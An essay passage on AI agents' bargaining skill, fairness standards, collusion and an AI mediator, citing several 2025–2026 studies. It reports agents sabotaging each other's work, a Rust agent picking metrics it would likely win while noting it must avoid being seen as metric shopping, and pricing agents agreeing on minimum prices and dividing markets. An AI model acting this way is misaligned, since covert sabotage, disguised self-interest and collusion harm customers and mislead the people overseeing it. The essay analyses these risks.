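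Unlike those agents, language models can talk, but that may not be enough if they are stricter about fairness than people are. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) asked people and models to judge ways of dividing goods. People accepted approximately fair shares about half the time, most models accepted them much less often, and models with advanced reasoning almost never did. When goods can't be split, such as a single hat that both parties want, an exactly fair division often doesn't exist. Agents that applied the same standard when bargaining would turn down many useful deals, although a model might judge a share unfair and still accept it in a negotiation.

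Agents can also bargain over which standard should settle a dispute. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three copies of a model were each told to rewrite the same program in a different language. They usually began by sabotaging each other's work. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 percent of the conflicts ended in a truce, sometimes after the agents agreed to a performance contest between the languages. In one such contest, the agent working in Rust had looked for measures that would seem neutral but that Rust would probably win, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The other two accepted the result. Insisting on objective criteria, as Fisher and Ury advise, ended the conflict, but it was also a way for the Rust agent to win.

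### Joint gains at other people's expense

Another objection is that a deal can benefit both bargainers and still harm others. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) describes collusion as secretive cooperation between some parties at the expense of others. Its standard example is companies acting together to keep prices high. After German petrol stations began using pricing algorithms, margins rose by 28 percent where two stations competed.

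Language models can coordinate prices without any instruction to collude. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a pricing game, each trying to maximize its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they read the public listings and matched each other's prices to the penny.

For example, suppose the sellers pay $10 for each item, 50 customers value it at $20 and another 50 value it at $15. If competition holds the price at $10, customers gain $750 in total and the sellers gain nothing. If the sellers agree to charge $18, only the first 50 customers buy. The sellers then gain $400 and the customers' gain falls to $100, so the combined gain is $250 lower. A benchmark that scored only the sellers would record $400 of created value.

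Even logrolling can be used to collude. One of Anthropic's agents wrote in the first round that it was "happy to coordinate who covers which niches". When sellers divide a market so that each gives up the customers it cares least about, they are trading across issues, just as parties to an ordinary contract do. The foundation's course says there is no clear technical line between cooperation and collusion.

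Supporters of bargaining skill can reply that this is a reason to regulate certain agreements, not to make agents worse at reaching them. Competition law already forbids human managers to fix prices, but it does not try to make them poor negotiators. Anthropic's agents also matched prices without negotiating, so withholding bargaining skill would not have stopped them. The reply is weaker if agents can collude in ways that regulators cannot detect, and Hammond and colleagues note that existing laws may not cover collusion that nobody intended.

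### Promoting the whole skill or selected parts

The main argument for promoting bargaining skill as a whole is that its components are hard to separate. A good trade requires understanding the other side, and a person whose agent cannot claim value needs protection from agents that can. Companies already have strong reasons to build agents that claim value for them. *Cooperative AI*, an introduction for newcomers, points out that others are developing these dual-use abilities anyway. If so, withholding them from public-interest projects would mostly hurt people who cannot pay for a strong agent. On this view, the priority is to give everyone a good agent, so that the advantages in claiming value cancel out and the gains from better trades remain.

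Those who would promote only some components of bargaining skill doubt that the skill will spread evenly, or that more of it will solve the hardest problems. Hammond and colleagues argue that when private information makes bargaining fail, the problem is the parties' incentives rather than their ability, so general advances in AI may not help. Anthropic also concluded from its experiments that coordination does not naturally follow from greater intelligence. Supporters of the selective approach favour work on logrolling, resisting manipulation and recognizing other ideas of fairness, along with rules that make it safer to be open.

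In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) tested a rule of this kind, which Raiffa proposed in 1985. Pairs of people first negotiated the sale of a web domain on their own. An AI intermediary running on GPT-4.1 then interviewed each person in confidence and proposed a revised deal, which replaced the original only if both accepted it. A buyer with an urgent deadline has good reason to hide it before the price is agreed, because the seller could use it to demand more. Once there is a deal to fall back on, the buyer can reveal it with much less risk.

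Both people accepted the new proposal in 65 of 75 pairs. The price stayed the same in 73 of the 75 proposals, and most changes were to other terms, such as when to pay and who would help with the transfer. People who had the intermediary rated their satisfaction with the final agreement 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 for those who didn't. Some of that difference may come from the attention of being interviewed, since the other group had no interview. The study also did not score how much each deal was worth. Still, each person could have kept the original deal, and most preferred the new one.

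The intermediary created value while barely changing how the pair had divided the money, which is what advocates of a selective approach want. For the same reason, it didn't help anyone who had already agreed to a bad price, since that person would have needed a better bargainer at the start.
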